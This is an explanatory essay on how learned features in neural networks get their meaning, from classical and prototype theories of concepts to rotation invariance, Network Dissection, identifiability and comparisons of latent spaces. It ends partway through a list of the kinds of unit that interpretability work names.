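# How the learned features of neural networks get their meaning

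## Features listed in advance and features learned from data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. Between the input (such as a photograph or a sentence) and the output (such as a label or the next word), the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers. These numbers encode properties of the input that help with the task, called learned features. Some of these features match things people already have words for, but the training procedure does not attach names to any of them. People have to work out what each one stands for by studying the trained network, and they can get it wrong.

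Philosophers, psychologists and early AI researchers mostly worked in the opposite order, starting with features that everybody could name, such as colour, size or having feathers, and building concepts out of them. This older approach is easier to understand, and its difficulties largely explain why people accept features without names.

### A concept as a checklist

According to the classical theory of concepts, a concept's definition is a list of attributes that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient, so something falls under the concept exactly when it has all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) repeats the stock example of *bachelor*, whose attributes are *unmarried* and *man*. Much of the theory's appeal is that one list explains how people acquire the concept (they combine the attributes), how they apply it (they check for each attribute)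 and what it refers to (whatever has all the attributes).

A branch of mathematics called formal concept analysis turns this idea into a procedure. The philosopher Jun Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, uses it to give the classical theory an exact form. The procedure starts from a table of objects and attributes, for instance this one, where 1 means that the animal has the attribute and 0 that it does not:

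| | feathers | flies | lays eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bat | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| penguin | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A concept is then a set of objects, called the extent, paired with a set of attributes, called the intent. The intent contains exactly the attributes that all the objects in the extent share, and the extent contains exactly the objects that have all those attributes.

The robin and the penguin both have feathers and lay eggs, and no other animal in the table has both attributes. The set of animals and the set of attributes therefore determine each other, and together they form the concept that English speakers call *bird*. The penguin does not get a concept to itself, because the robin shares both of its attributes. Checking every combination gives four concepts in total: the birds; the fliers (robin and bat); the robin, which has all three attributes; and the whole collection,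 whose members have no attribute in common.

The concepts depend on which columns the table includes. Without "feathers" and "lays eggs", the only concepts left are the fliers and the whole collection, and *bird* can't be recovered from the remaining column. With an extra column for "swims", the penguin gets its own concept. If only "feathers" is removed, *bird* survives as "lays eggs", but adding a row for a crocodile would put the crocodile in that concept too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes a stricter standard, in which the conditions must hold across all possible worlds. No table of actual animals could establish that. In the table above, feathers and egg-laying pick out the same two animals, so the data give no reason to call either attribute more essential.

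### Replacing definitions with similarity

People classify a trout as a fish faster and more reliably than they do an eel, although both meet the definition of *fish*, whatever it is. The classical theory is consistent with this finding but doesn't explain it. Definitions have also proved hard to find. Ludwig Wittgenstein's famous example was *game*: football, Go and Tetris resemble one another in various ways, without any one property that all games share. Philosophers have written dozens of papers on *knowledge* since Edmund Gettier attacked the traditional definition in 1963, and still haven't agreed on a replacement.

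In prototype theory, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed from Wittgenstein's remark, a concept is a set of properties that its members typically have, rather than a strict definition. An object falls under the concept if it has enough of these properties. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a penguin, which has enough of the typical properties of birds to count as a bird, though an atypical one. In exemplar theory, which is closely related, people compare a new object with instances they remember, such as a particular sparrow, instead of with an average.

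Both theories need a measure of similarity. A simple one, which Otsuka gives, adds up the differences between two objects *a* and *b* over all the attributes:

d(a, b) = w₁·|x₁(a) − x₁(b)| + w₂·|x₂(a) − x₂(b)| + …

Here xᵢ(a) is the value of attribute *i* for object *a*, and the weight wᵢ is how much that attribute matters. The smaller the distance d, the more similar the objects. In the animal table, with every weight at 1, the robin is at distance 1 from the penguin (they differ only in flying) and at distance 2 from the bat. Raising the weight for flying to 3 increases the robin's distance from the penguin to 3 but leaves its distance from the bat at 2, so the robin is now closer to the bat.

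The formula captures typicality, which definitions could not explain. Averaging nine flying birds and one penguin gives the prototype (1, 0.9, 1) for feathers, flight and egg-laying. With equal weights, a robin is 0.1 from the prototype, a penguin 0.9 and a bat 2.1. But a person still has to supply the features, and now the weights as well.

### Why choosing the columns is hard

Nelson Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, showed that resemblance between things is little help in choosing the right columns. If having a property is just belonging to some group of things, then any two things have exactly as many properties in common as any other two. The three animals form seven groups, three with one member, three with two, and one with all of them. The robin and the penguin are together in exactly two of these, the group of just those two and the group of all three, and every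 other pair also shares exactly two. With *n* things in the universe, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² groups, because each of the other *n* − 2 things can be either in or out. In an infinite universe, any two things share infinitely many.

Goodman agreed that it was more to the point to count only important properties, since most of these groups are junk, but he observed that importance shifts with context and interest. At an airport check-in, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passenger about where it is going. Which two suitcases are most alike depends on who is comparing them. Psychologists came to much the same view. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) quotes an earlier conclusion by Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin that the explanation lies in determining which attributes people select. On this view,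 similarity is at least as much a result of having a concept as a cause of it.

Early AI researchers ran into the practical version of the problem when they built expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist, such as a doctor, by applying rules to a store of knowledge that people had to supply. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, listed acquiring experts' knowledge among the important problems of the field. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, called it a "well-known and crucial bottleneck". They reviewed two systems that engineers had built after interviewing an expert, one of which helped other engineers choose a method of structural analysis. Deciding which attributes matter for such a task, and which objects have them, takes knowledge of the domain and some ingenuity. The difficulty is now called "Feigenbaum's bottleneck".

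A program that learns from examples may still depend on features chosen by a person. *From Shallow to Deep Interactions Between Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Machine Learning* (Amel, 2019) describes a common arrangement in which each observation is a list of *p* numerical attributes. A person chooses the attributes, and a linear model learns the weights in the formula above, one for each attribute. Reading the weights as an explanation of what matters assumes that the attributes are uncorrelated and well chosen.

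### Whether people create features too

People may not work from a fixed list of features either. Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut (1998), in *The development of features in object concepts*, argued that learning to sort things into categories can give a person new features. They complained that most experiments on concept learning hid this process by using stimuli with obvious features, such as white squares.

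Schyns and colleagues based their argument partly on experiments with "Martian rocks", irregular three-dimensional blobs that people at first divided into parts in very different ways. The rocks in each category shared a few adjoining lumps and were otherwise random in shape. After learning the categories, participants outlined the parts that seemed relevant to them and tended to choose the shared lumps, which they had not done before training. Schyns and colleagues argued against explaining this as a shift of attention to parts that people had seen all along, because that would require an implausibly large stock of ready-made parts.

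A more tightly controlled experiment used "Martian cells". Cells in category X had a blob *x*, those in category Y had a blob *y*, and those in category XY had the two blobs joined together. One group of participants learned X, then Y, then XY; the other learned XY first. Everyone then saw test cells that contained both blobs, but separated. The group that had started with X and Y sorted these cells into XY, while the group that had started with XY sorted them into X or Y. Both groups could sort ordinary members of all three categories, so both could see *x* and *y*. The most likely explanation is that the first group had come to see the joined blobs as two features side by side, and the second group as a single feature.

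This is good evidence that the order of learning changes how people carve up a shape. It is less clear that it shows people creating a feature out of nothing. As Schyns and colleagues acknowledged, a person who lacks a feature behaves the same way as a person who has it but gives it an attention weight of zero, so any evidence for creation has to be indirect. They also granted that any new visual feature reduces in some sense to signals from the retina. Hummel and Kellman (1998) pressed this point in *Finding the Pope in the pizza*, examining what it could mean for a new feature not to be derivable from the old ones. Perruchet and Vinter (1998) accepted that people create features but doubted that categories drive the process. They presented data that they took to show that correct category labels are unnecessary, and preferred to treat new features as a by-product of attention to incoming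 information.

A small puzzle from the same article shows how a new feature can help. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to one category, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) belong to the other. When the pairs are plotted as the corners of a square, the categories sit on opposite diagonals, so no straight line separates them. Adding a third number to each pair, which is 1 when the first two are equal and 0 when they differ, makes the problem trivial. The third number alone determines the category, so the only difficulty is finding the right feature to add.

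### How a neural network makes its own columns

A neural network can find such columns through training. Its input is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. For a picture, these may be the brightness values of the pixels. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose a picture has only two pixels, with brightness 1 and 0.5. Its input vector is then (1, 0.5).

The network processes this vector in layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies every number that it receives by a weight of its own and adds up the products. It usually adds a constant too, which is zero in this example. It then puts the sum through a nonlinear function. One common choice is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. Let one unit have the weights 0.9 and 0.4, and another the weights −0.51 and 0.4:

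- 0.9 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1, and tanh(1.1) ≈ 0.8
- −0.51 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.31, and tanh(−0.31) ≈ −0.3

The two units have activations 0.8 and −0.3, and the layer's activation vector is (0.8, −0.3). A neuron is a single unit like these, inside the network and with one output number. Without the nonlinear step, a stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum, which, like a straight line, could not separate the equal pairs from the unequal ones.

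Suppose the task is to decide whether the picture shows a bird. A last unit multiplies the two activations by weights 2 and −1 and adds the results, which gives 2 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.9. The standard formula 1/(1 + e⁻¹·⁹) turns this score into a probability of about 0.87. The loss measures how bad the answer was. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct answer, so the loss is −ln 0.87, or about 0.14, if the picture shows a bird and −ln 0.13, or about 2.04, if it doesn't.

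Training starts from random weights. For each batch of examples, the procedure computes whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in that direction. If all goes well, the network gives good answers after many repetitions. The loss compares the final output with the correct answer and does not specify what the first activation in the middle layer should represent. The number 0.8 arose because weights that produce such numbers led to a low loss.

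The two activations can serve as coordinates, so each picture becomes a point in a plane. This plane is the layer's latent space, the space of its possible activation vectors. Real networks work the same way, but their latent spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A latent feature is a variable that the trained network encodes in that space and that nobody specified in advance.

In the animal table, the penguin's row is (1, 0, 1), which means that it has feathers, does not fly, and lays eggs. Anyone can read the row because a person wrote the column headings before filling it in. The vector (0.8, −0.3) is also a row, but its columns have no headings. The 0.8 might reflect feathers, the blue sky behind most photographs of birds, or some mixture of beaks and branches. It might also reflect nothing in particular on its own, since training does not necessarily determine which axes of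 the space carry the information.

Otsuka describes word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns a vector for each word from a body of text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each word enters as a list of 10,000 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1, and the network compresses it to a few hundred numbers. Words with similar meanings end up with vectors that point in similar directions. Starting with the vector for *king*, subtracting the vector for *male* and adding the vector for *female* gives a point close to *queen*. The positions of words relative to one another therefore make sense to a reader, although Otsuka notes that the few hundred dimensions usually have no specific meaning.

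Today's language models mostly use a design called the transformer. It cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Each layer reads this vector, computes a change and adds the change to the vector. If r is the vector before a layer and f(r) is the change, the vector afterwards is r + f(r). For example, a change of (0.1, 0.5) would turn (0.8, −0.3) into (0.9, 0.2). In the part of a layer called attention, the change also depends on the vectors of other tokens. The running vector is called the residual stream. At the end, the model converts it into a probability for each possible next token. During basic training, the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. As in the two-pixel network, the numbers in the residual stream have no headings.

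Researchers can inspect a network directly, which they could not do with the participants in the Martian cells study. They can record every activation before and after training, so they need not guess from behaviour alone whether something new has appeared, though what it means remains an open question.

### Digging from both ends

Otsuka calls the older approach "feature-first". It starts with features and treats concepts as combinations of them, or as regions in the space they span. Otsuka describes these features as "mostly ostensible". An ostensible feature, in this sense, is a property that people can point to and have named before the analysis starts, such as colour, size or having feathers.

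In the "representation-first" approach, training produces the representations, which are points in the latent space, and people then look for features in them. The word "feature" here refers to something people hope to find in the trained network, rather than something a person specified in advance, as in the animal table.

The feature-first approach fits the facts poorly. Nobody has managed to define *game* or *human* by combining familiar traits, and every result depends on a choice of columns and weights that the method cannot supply. Deep networks seem largely to avoid these problems. They extract useful features from the data and handle new cases well, although Otsuka makes this claim with some reservations. However, the features they learn are hard to interpret, and finding meaning in a trained network also requires some prior idea of what would count as a meaningful feature.

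Otsuka compares the two approaches to digging a tunnel from opposite sides. One starts from named features and builds up to complex concepts, while the other starts from a trained network and breaks its representations down into understandable pieces. The challenge is to meet in the middle. The comparison is optimistic, because tunnel crews meet by following a common line that surveyors fixed in advance, and nobody has fixed one for these two approaches.

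Adversarial attacks give some reason to doubt that the features a network learns always match those that people perceive. In such an attack, someone changes a picture so slightly that people hardly notice, and the network then misclassifies it. Otsuka cites one account on which this happens because the network relies on complex features that differ from those people perceive. If so, some of what makes a network accurate may correspond to nothing that people can point to.

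One way to divide a latent space into features starts from the ways in which things can change. In a picture of a face, for example, hair length can change without hair colour changing. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each of these independent changes affects only its own part of the latent space. A part that responds only to changes in hair length can then reasonably be called a feature and named "hair length". This definition is precise and does not depend on words, but to apply it, someone has to decide which changes count as separate kinds, and people tend to start with the ones they can already name.

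## Why training leaves the axes of a latent space without names

The activations 0.8 and −0.3 in the two-pixel network had no names. A single activation may also be the wrong thing to name, because the same network could often have stored the same information along different axes, with the same answers and the same loss.

### A network that learned two family trees

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (1986) described an early example of a network that learned its own features, small enough to follow in full. He trained it on facts about two families, one English and one Italian. Each family has twelve members, and the two family trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Each fact is a triple of a person, a relationship and a second person, such as (Colin, aunt, Jennifer).

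Each person and each of the twelve relationships (father, mother, uncle, aunt and so on) has its own input unit, as each word does in word2vec. This encoding makes any two people exactly as alike as any other two, much as in Goodman's argument about shared properties. Hinton chose it to remove any cue that might suggest the right features.

The 24 person units feed six hidden units, and the relationship units feed six others. Two more hidden layers follow, and then 24 output units, one for each person. Colin has two aunts, Margaret and Jennifer, so if the input is Colin and *aunt*, their output units should be on and the rest off. The trees contain 104 facts. Hinton kept four back and trained the network on the other 100, going through them 1,500 times.

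Afterwards he drew the 24 weights leading into each of the six hidden units for people. Only one person's input unit is on at a time, so each weight determines how the hidden unit responds to one person. One unit mostly distinguished the English from the Italians. Another tracked the three generations, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and a third tracked the branch of the family. Most of the units ignored nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar activation vectors. The training facts never mention generations or branches. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described the same network and noted that these features were "not at all explicit in the input and output encodings".

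Such features are useful because they let one rule cover many facts. A husband and wife in these trees always belong to the same generation. If one unit encodes the first person's generation, a later unit can combine it with *husband* to favour answers of that generation, so the network doesn't have to store each marriage separately. Hinton called this kind of step a micro-inference.

He was surprised at first that none of the six units encoded the first person's sex. The likely reason is that every relationship on the list already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the first person's sex adds nothing. One of the six hidden units for relationships did encode the sex of the answer. If the list had included *spouse*, the first person's sex would have been useful. A latent space can therefore lack an obvious property with an everyday name just because that property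 wasn't useful for the task.

Hinton trained the network twice, from different random starting weights. One run got all four held-out facts right and the other got three. Eight trials are not many, but they were fairly demanding because the first person in each held-out fact had appeared in training only with other answers, so direct correlations between input and output favored wrong answers. The networks also tended slightly to activate the correct person's counterpart in the other family, which fits the idea that they used one structure for both trees.

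Hinton gave three of the six units the names *nationality*, *generation* and *branch*. He knew the trees and had laid out his drawings with each Italian below the matching English person. He also suggested listing the people for whom a unit is active instead of asking whether it "really" means that somebody is old. On this view, each unit divides the people into two groups (ignoring intermediate activations), and training searches for divisions that make the facts easy to express. Twenty-four people can be divided into two groups in 2²³ − 1 = 8,388,607 ways, and English has words for very few of them. For a network that takes photographs, the list of inputs that activate a unit would be too long to write out.

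To make the weights easier to interpret, Hinton shrank each of them by 0.2% after every update, so that useless ones faded. This amounts to penalizing the sum of the squared weights. A single connection with weight 4 adds 16 to the penalty, while two units that together have the same effect, with weights of 2 each, add only 8. Hinton noted that two units sometimes ended up with very similar weights for this reason. The shrinking could thus spread one feature over two units, which makes single units harder to interpret.

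### Turning the axes without changing the answer

Suppose a hidden layer has the activation vector (3, 1), and the output unit has the weights (2, −1). The output unit's score is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. If both vectors are rotated by 90 degrees, the activations become (−1, 3), the weights become (1, 2), and the score is still −1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 5.

A rotation of 90 degrees only swaps the axes and reverses one of them, but a rotation of 45 degrees mixes them. The activations become about (1.41, 2.83) and the weights about (2.12, 0.71), and the score is still 3 + 2 = 5. If the first activation originally tracked feathers and the second tracked blue sky, each new activation depends on both. The rotated network gives the same answers as the original, but anyone who studied its activations one at a time would not find a separate feature for feathers or for sky.

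The same holds for any rotation Q in any number of dimensions, because rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged: (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h. Rotating the weights that lead into the layer is enough to make the network produce the rotated activations. Every input then gets the same score as before, so the loss is also the same, and more training data cannot help choose between the two sets of axes. With ordinary gradient descent, the choice depends on the random starting weights.

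Psychologists met this problem long before in factor analysis, which explains the correlations between many test scores by a few hidden factors. Suppose two vocabulary tests each have weight 0.8 on a verbal factor and 0 on a mathematical one, while two arithmetic tests have the reverse. The model then predicts a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between tests of the same kind and 0 between tests of different kinds. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives the vocabulary tests weights of about 0.57 and −0.57, and the arithmetic tests 0.57 and 0.57. The predicted correlations stay the same, at 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 and 0.32 − 0.32 = 0, but the factors now look like general ability and a leaning towards arithmetic. Analysts usually choose the rotation that gives each test only a few large weights. This makes the result easier to read, but it fits the correlations no better than the other rotations.

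### Why neurons are special axes

The two networks' scores can differ once a nonlinear step comes between the layer and the readout. The ReLU, a common choice in modern networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It leaves (3, 1) unchanged, so the first network still scores 5. But it turns (−1, 3) into (0, 3), so the rotated network now scores 0 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 6.

| | activations | after the ReLU | readout weights | score |
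|---|---|---|---|---|
| original axes | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, −1) | 5 |
| turned by 90 degrees | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | 6 |

The ReLU acts on each neuron's value separately, so rotating the axes before applying it would generally change the result. This makes the axes that the neurons define special. The residual stream of a transformer depends much less on its choice of axes. Layers mostly read it through weighted sums, so one could rotate its axes, adjust the weights of every layer that reads or writes it to match, and leave the network's computation almost unchanged.

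Even neurons can be changed in some ways without affecting the network's output. Two of them can be swapped, along with their weights, so Hinton's six units for people could be in any of 720 orders. With a ReLU, the scale is also arbitrary. Doubling the weights into the first neuron changes the activations to (6, 1), and halving its readout weight changes the readout weights to (1, −1), so the score is still 6 − 1 = 5. With tanh, the function in the two-pixel network, a neuron can change sign. An activation of −0.8 read with weight −2 contributes 1.6, just as 0.8 and 2 did. A neuron labeled "English" in one training run may therefore be in a different position in the next run, or be active for the Italians instead.

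These changes are harmless, because the neuron still draws the same line between the same inputs. Sometimes, though, the loss permits quite different sets of neurons. Rumelhart and colleagues, in their account of back-propagation (the procedure that computes how each weight affects the loss), trained a network to detect whether a row of six zeros and ones reads the same in both directions. Two hidden units were enough. If x₁ to x₆ are the six digits, one of the units adds up

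14.2·(x₁ − x₆) − 3.6·(x₂ − x₅) + 7.2·(x₃ − x₄)

and the other computes almost exactly the negative of this sum. For a symmetrical row every bracket is zero, and a negative constant keeps both units off. Any other row turns one of them on, which switches the output off.

The three weights are close to the ratio 4:1:2, so differences in one bracket never cancel those in the others. But assigning the sizes 1, 2 and 4 to the brackets in any order, with any choice of signs, would work equally well over the full set of 64 rows. That gives 48 possible versions of the first unit. Each version is on for 28 of the 56 rows that are not symmetrical, and the 28 rows usually differ between versions. The ordinary word *symmetrical* describes what the output detects, but the hidden unit's feature is best described by its formula.

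### Rotating a trained network

Neurons are special axes, but they need not represent anything a person can interpret. Earlier research on image networks had found no difference in interpretability between single neurons and random mixtures of neurons. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this on an AlexNet image classifier they had trained to recognise types of place, such as kitchens and coasts.

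"Network Dissection" (Bau et al., 2017) counts interpretable units without relying on anyone's impression. It uses a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked down to the pixel. For each unit, the method finds the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations, and marks the locations above it. It then compares the marked region with the region that each concept covers, over the whole collection. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two regions cover. A unit that scores above 0.04 for a concept counts as a detector for it.

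A unit can pass this threshold and count as a detector even when most of the pixels it marks lie outside the object. Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels, table lamps cover 100 pixels, and 10 pixels belong to both. The combined region has 190 pixels, so the score is 10/190, or about 0.05. The unit passes as a lamp detector, although 90 of its 100 pixels lie elsewhere. Bau and colleagues reported that using other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

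They scored a whole layer by counting the different concepts that had at least one detector. They did this for the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer (one in which each unit applies the same weights at every location of the picture). Then they applied a random rotation to the axes in 256 dimensions, so that each new axis was a mixture of the old ones, and counted again. The number of concepts fell by 80%. They also tried partial rotations, and the further they turned the axes, the more the number fell.

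The rotation does not reduce the network's accuracy, because the later layers can begin by undoing it and then work with the same numbers as before. Bau and colleagues concluded that interpretability is separate from discriminative power, so a layer can be good at telling things apart without having interpretable axes. They also rejected the hypothesis that interpretable concepts lie along most directions. If they did, a random rotation would have replaced one set of concepts with another of about the same size.

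This is strong evidence that the neurons of that layer were better axes than random ones, but a carefully chosen set of directions might still match more concepts. The count also depends on the labels. Bau and colleagues pointed out that a unit gets a low score if it responds to something people would recognise but that is missing from the collection. When they asked people to judge units in the same layer, the raters agreed with an existing human interpretation for 194 of the 256. For those 194 units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the labels that people had written.

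### What unlabelled data can settle

Training might find the right axes from the data if it aimed directly at them. In a set of portraits, for example, hair length and hair colour might vary independently, and a method could look for latent variables that do the same. Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would determine its latent variables, apart from harmless changes such as reordering them.

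Independent component analysis is the classic method for recovering hidden sources from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from microphones that each pick up everyone in a room. It assumes that the sources vary independently. When the mixtures are weighted sums, success depends on the shape of the sources' distributions. Suppose there are two sources, both following the standard bell curve (the Gaussian distribution). The probability of a pair of values then depends only on the sum of their squares, which rotation doesn't change. For example, (3, 1) and (−1, 3) are a quarter turn apart, and both give 10. The method therefore can't detect from the data whether the sources have been rotated.

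Suppose two independent sources are each equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. Plotted against each other, their values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes it a diamond, and the coordinates along the new axes are no longer independent, because when one is at its extreme, the other must be zero. A method that looks for independence can therefore find the original axes. In general, independent sources can be recovered from weighted sums as long as at most one of them is Gaussian, though their order, sign and scale cannot be determined.

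A neural network can compute more than weighted sums, and this solution fails once the mixing can be any smooth function. For example, we can give each portrait a percentile for hair length and one for hair colour, then convert each percentile into the matching value on the bell curve. The two values are independent and Gaussian, so we can rotate them by 45 degrees without changing their distribution, then convert them back into percentiles. A portrait at the 84th percentile for length and the 50th for colour has the values 1 and 0. Rotating these in a suitable direction gives 0.71 and 0.71, which is the 76th percentile on both new scales.

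The new scales are independent of each other, as length and colour were, and together they contain the same information. But each one mixes length with colour. A generator that takes the new scales as input, converts them back to length and colour, and draws the portrait would produce the same pictures in the same proportions, so no number of unlabelled portraits could provide evidence for one description over the other.

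In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a result about disentangled representations. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, summarise it as showing that a completely unsupervised method cannot derive meaningful latent features, and that suitable inductive biases are necessary. An inductive bias is an assumption built into a method that favours some solutions over others. Unsupervised methods can still succeed in practice, but the result implies that when they do, something besides the data's distribution and the independence of the factors has contributed.

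Several kinds of added assumption can fix the axes. One is to limit the mixing, for example to weighted sums of sources that are not Gaussian. Another is that an observed condition, such as the time or place of each recording, changes the sources in different ways. Suppose two Gaussian sources have equal spread by day, but at night the first has twice the spread of the second. The daytime data form a round cloud with no preferred axes, but the nighttime data form an ellipse whose long axis points along the first source. With nonlinear mixing, this approach requires enough different conditions and some restrictions on how the sources respond to them.

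Pairs of examples can also help separate the factors. If a collection shows the same faces before and after a haircut, and the method assumes that few factors change within a pair, then a variable for hair length alone fits better than one that mixes length with colour. Another useful assumption is sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at a time. A separate theorem shows that, under certain conditions, sparsity makes the solution unique.

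All of these are assumptions about where the data came from, and the data may not satisfy them. For example, a haircut often comes with new styling, and then the pairs isolate a blend of hair length and styling. The algorithm returns a set of variables whether or not the assumptions hold. Even when an assumption is true and the variables are the right ones, they are columns of numbers whose order and sign are arbitrary. Someone still has to look at the portraits to decide that the second column, with its sign flipped, is hair length.

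### Meaning as position in a space

Perhaps the axes do not need names. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued that the meaning of a network's activation vector depends on its position relative to other possible activation vectors. On this view, which critics called state-space semantics, *dog* means what it does partly because it lies near *wolf* and far from *lightbulb*. The view explains why people recognise a word more quickly after seeing a related one, and it fits the typicality effects that troubled the classical theory of concepts.

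Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked Churchland's account in 1992. On that account, two people share a concept if their concepts occupy similar positions in the same space. But two spaces can only be the same if their dimensions are the same, and since positions are supposed to carry meaning, the dimensions must have the same meaning too. Fodor and Lepore asked what could settle whether they do, and called this "just the old semantic identity problem back again". For example, two networks may have different numbers of neurons and entirely different weights, so there is no obvious sense in which the fourth axis of one is the same as any axis of the other.

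Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, propose comparing two networks by the distances between points, ignoring the axes. They give both networks the same *m* inputs and record the hidden activations. In each network, they measure the distance between the activations for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of inputs. Then they correlate the two lists of distances. A correlation near 1 means that inputs close together in one network are close together in the other.

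Rotating a latent space doesn't change the distances between its points, so two networks can be compared by correlating the distances each one puts between the same inputs. Suppose three inputs have the activations (3, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 5). The distances between them are 3, 4 and 5. A rotation of 90 degrees moves the points to (−1, 3), (−1, 0) and (−5, 0) but leaves the distances unchanged, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1. It also stays at 1 if the space is shifted, reflected or uniformly enlarged, and the two networks can have different numbers of dimensions.

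Laakso and Cottrell tried the measure on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. Three represented the measured intensity of light at various wavelengths, as decimals, binary digits or bumps of activity across several units. The fourth, called sequential, used only the digits of the sample's number in a list sorted by colour.

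Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding. Networks with the same encoding but different starting weights correlated above 0.87, and networks with different wavelength encodings correlated above 0.8. In a second experiment they varied the number of hidden units from 3 to 10, and the average correlation within each encoding was 0.93. They took this as an answer to Fodor and Lepore, because one can establish that two spaces are alike without knowing what any dimension means.

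The evidence is good for networks with the same input encoding, but weaker for different "species", which have different encodings. The three wavelength encodings were already similar before training. The binary version had a correlation of about 0.6 with the other two, and those two had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other. Only the sequential encoding differed greatly from the rest. In the second experiment, networks trained on it had a correlation of only about 0.3 with networks trained on wavelengths. This is close to the correlation between the networks' hidden activations and their own inputs, which averaged 0.23 for wavelengths and 0.33 for the sequential code. Laakso and Cottrell thought the low correlation between networks was most likely because they had trained these networks for less time.

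Some agreement is also likely whatever the networks encode, because they all learned the same five labels. If training pulls the samples into five tight clusters, most of the variation in distance comes from whether two samples share a label. The distances in two networks could then correlate strongly even if the networks arrange the shades within each colour in unrelated ways.

The scale of a neuron causes a different problem. If we multiply the first activation of the three points above by 10 and divide its readout weight by 10, the network still computes the same scores for every input, including new or noisy ones, even with a ReLU. But the points are now (30, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 5), with distances of 30, 4 and about 30.3, and the correlation of these distances with the original 3, 4 and 5 is about 0.01. Two networks that behave identically can therefore look almost unrelated when we compare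 these distances. Conversely, two networks with identical hidden activations can give different answers if their readout weights differ.

The measure also needs labels that match each activation in one network to its counterpart in the other, and Laakso and Cottrell take these labels from the inputs. This is reasonable, but it means the comparison depends on the outside world. The distances alone would not show that a given point stands for red. A defender of Churchland could accept this and say that a network's connections to its inputs also contribute to meaning, but then position alone would not determine meaning.

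In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) made a more general objection, that similar meanings cannot replace identical ones, however similarity is measured. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is much like being dead, but a theory that treats the two as interchangeable will be wrong about whether "Nixon is dead" is true. A landscape with a tiger in it may closely resemble the same landscape without one, but an animal's life can depend on the difference. Similar things are always similar in some particular respect, and it can matter which respect that is.

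The objection is reasonable when similarity is measured by a single correlation. A value of 0.93 summarizes all pairs of inputs, and the two networks could still differ on the few that matter most. The measure also brings back the problem of choosing columns, because Laakso and Cottrell compute distance along whatever axes training produced, so a dimension with large activations counts for more whether or not it affects the output. But Fodor and Lepore set a high standard by asking for a theory of meaning that would explain truth, translation and how sentences get their meaning from words. A researcher comparing two image classifiers may be satisfied to know that both separate greens from blues.

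Later work suggests caution even about that more modest use. Townsend (2023) extended the method to simple face-recognition networks and found that the relations between categories of faces can vary from one network to another, and may be artificial instead of matching intuitive concepts. Neuroscientists use a similar correlation of distances, called representational similarity analysis, to compare brains with deep networks. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed how such comparisons can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism, which might explain why studies of primate vision and deep networks have contradicted one another. There are now many rival measures, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls for researchers to agree on core principles for choosing among them. Much of the choice depends on which changes to a representation the measure should ignore. Laakso and Cottrell's measure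 ignores rotation, even though rotation can make single neurons unreadable, but it responds to the stretching of one axis, which leaves each neuron as readable as before.

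## Which parts of a network can be given a meaning

Before anyone can name a learned feature, they have to choose the part of the network that will carry the name. Comparing distances, as Laakso and Cottrell did, avoids this choice, but a description has to describe something in particular. Researchers mostly use four kinds of unit, which the two-pixel network and its activation vector (0.8, −0.3) can illustrate:

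- A neuron is one position in the vector. The first neuron here has the activation 0.8.
- A direction can point anywhere in the latent space. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), for example, the vector extends 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. A neuron is the special case of a direction that lies along an axis.
- A dictionary entry is one direction from a long list, which a second network learns so that a few entries added together can rebuild any activation vector. If the list contained (0.94, −0.35), that entry alone, at strength 0.85, would rebuild this vector almost exactly.
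- A component of the weights is a piece of the calculation that a layer performs, rather than of the activations that come out.

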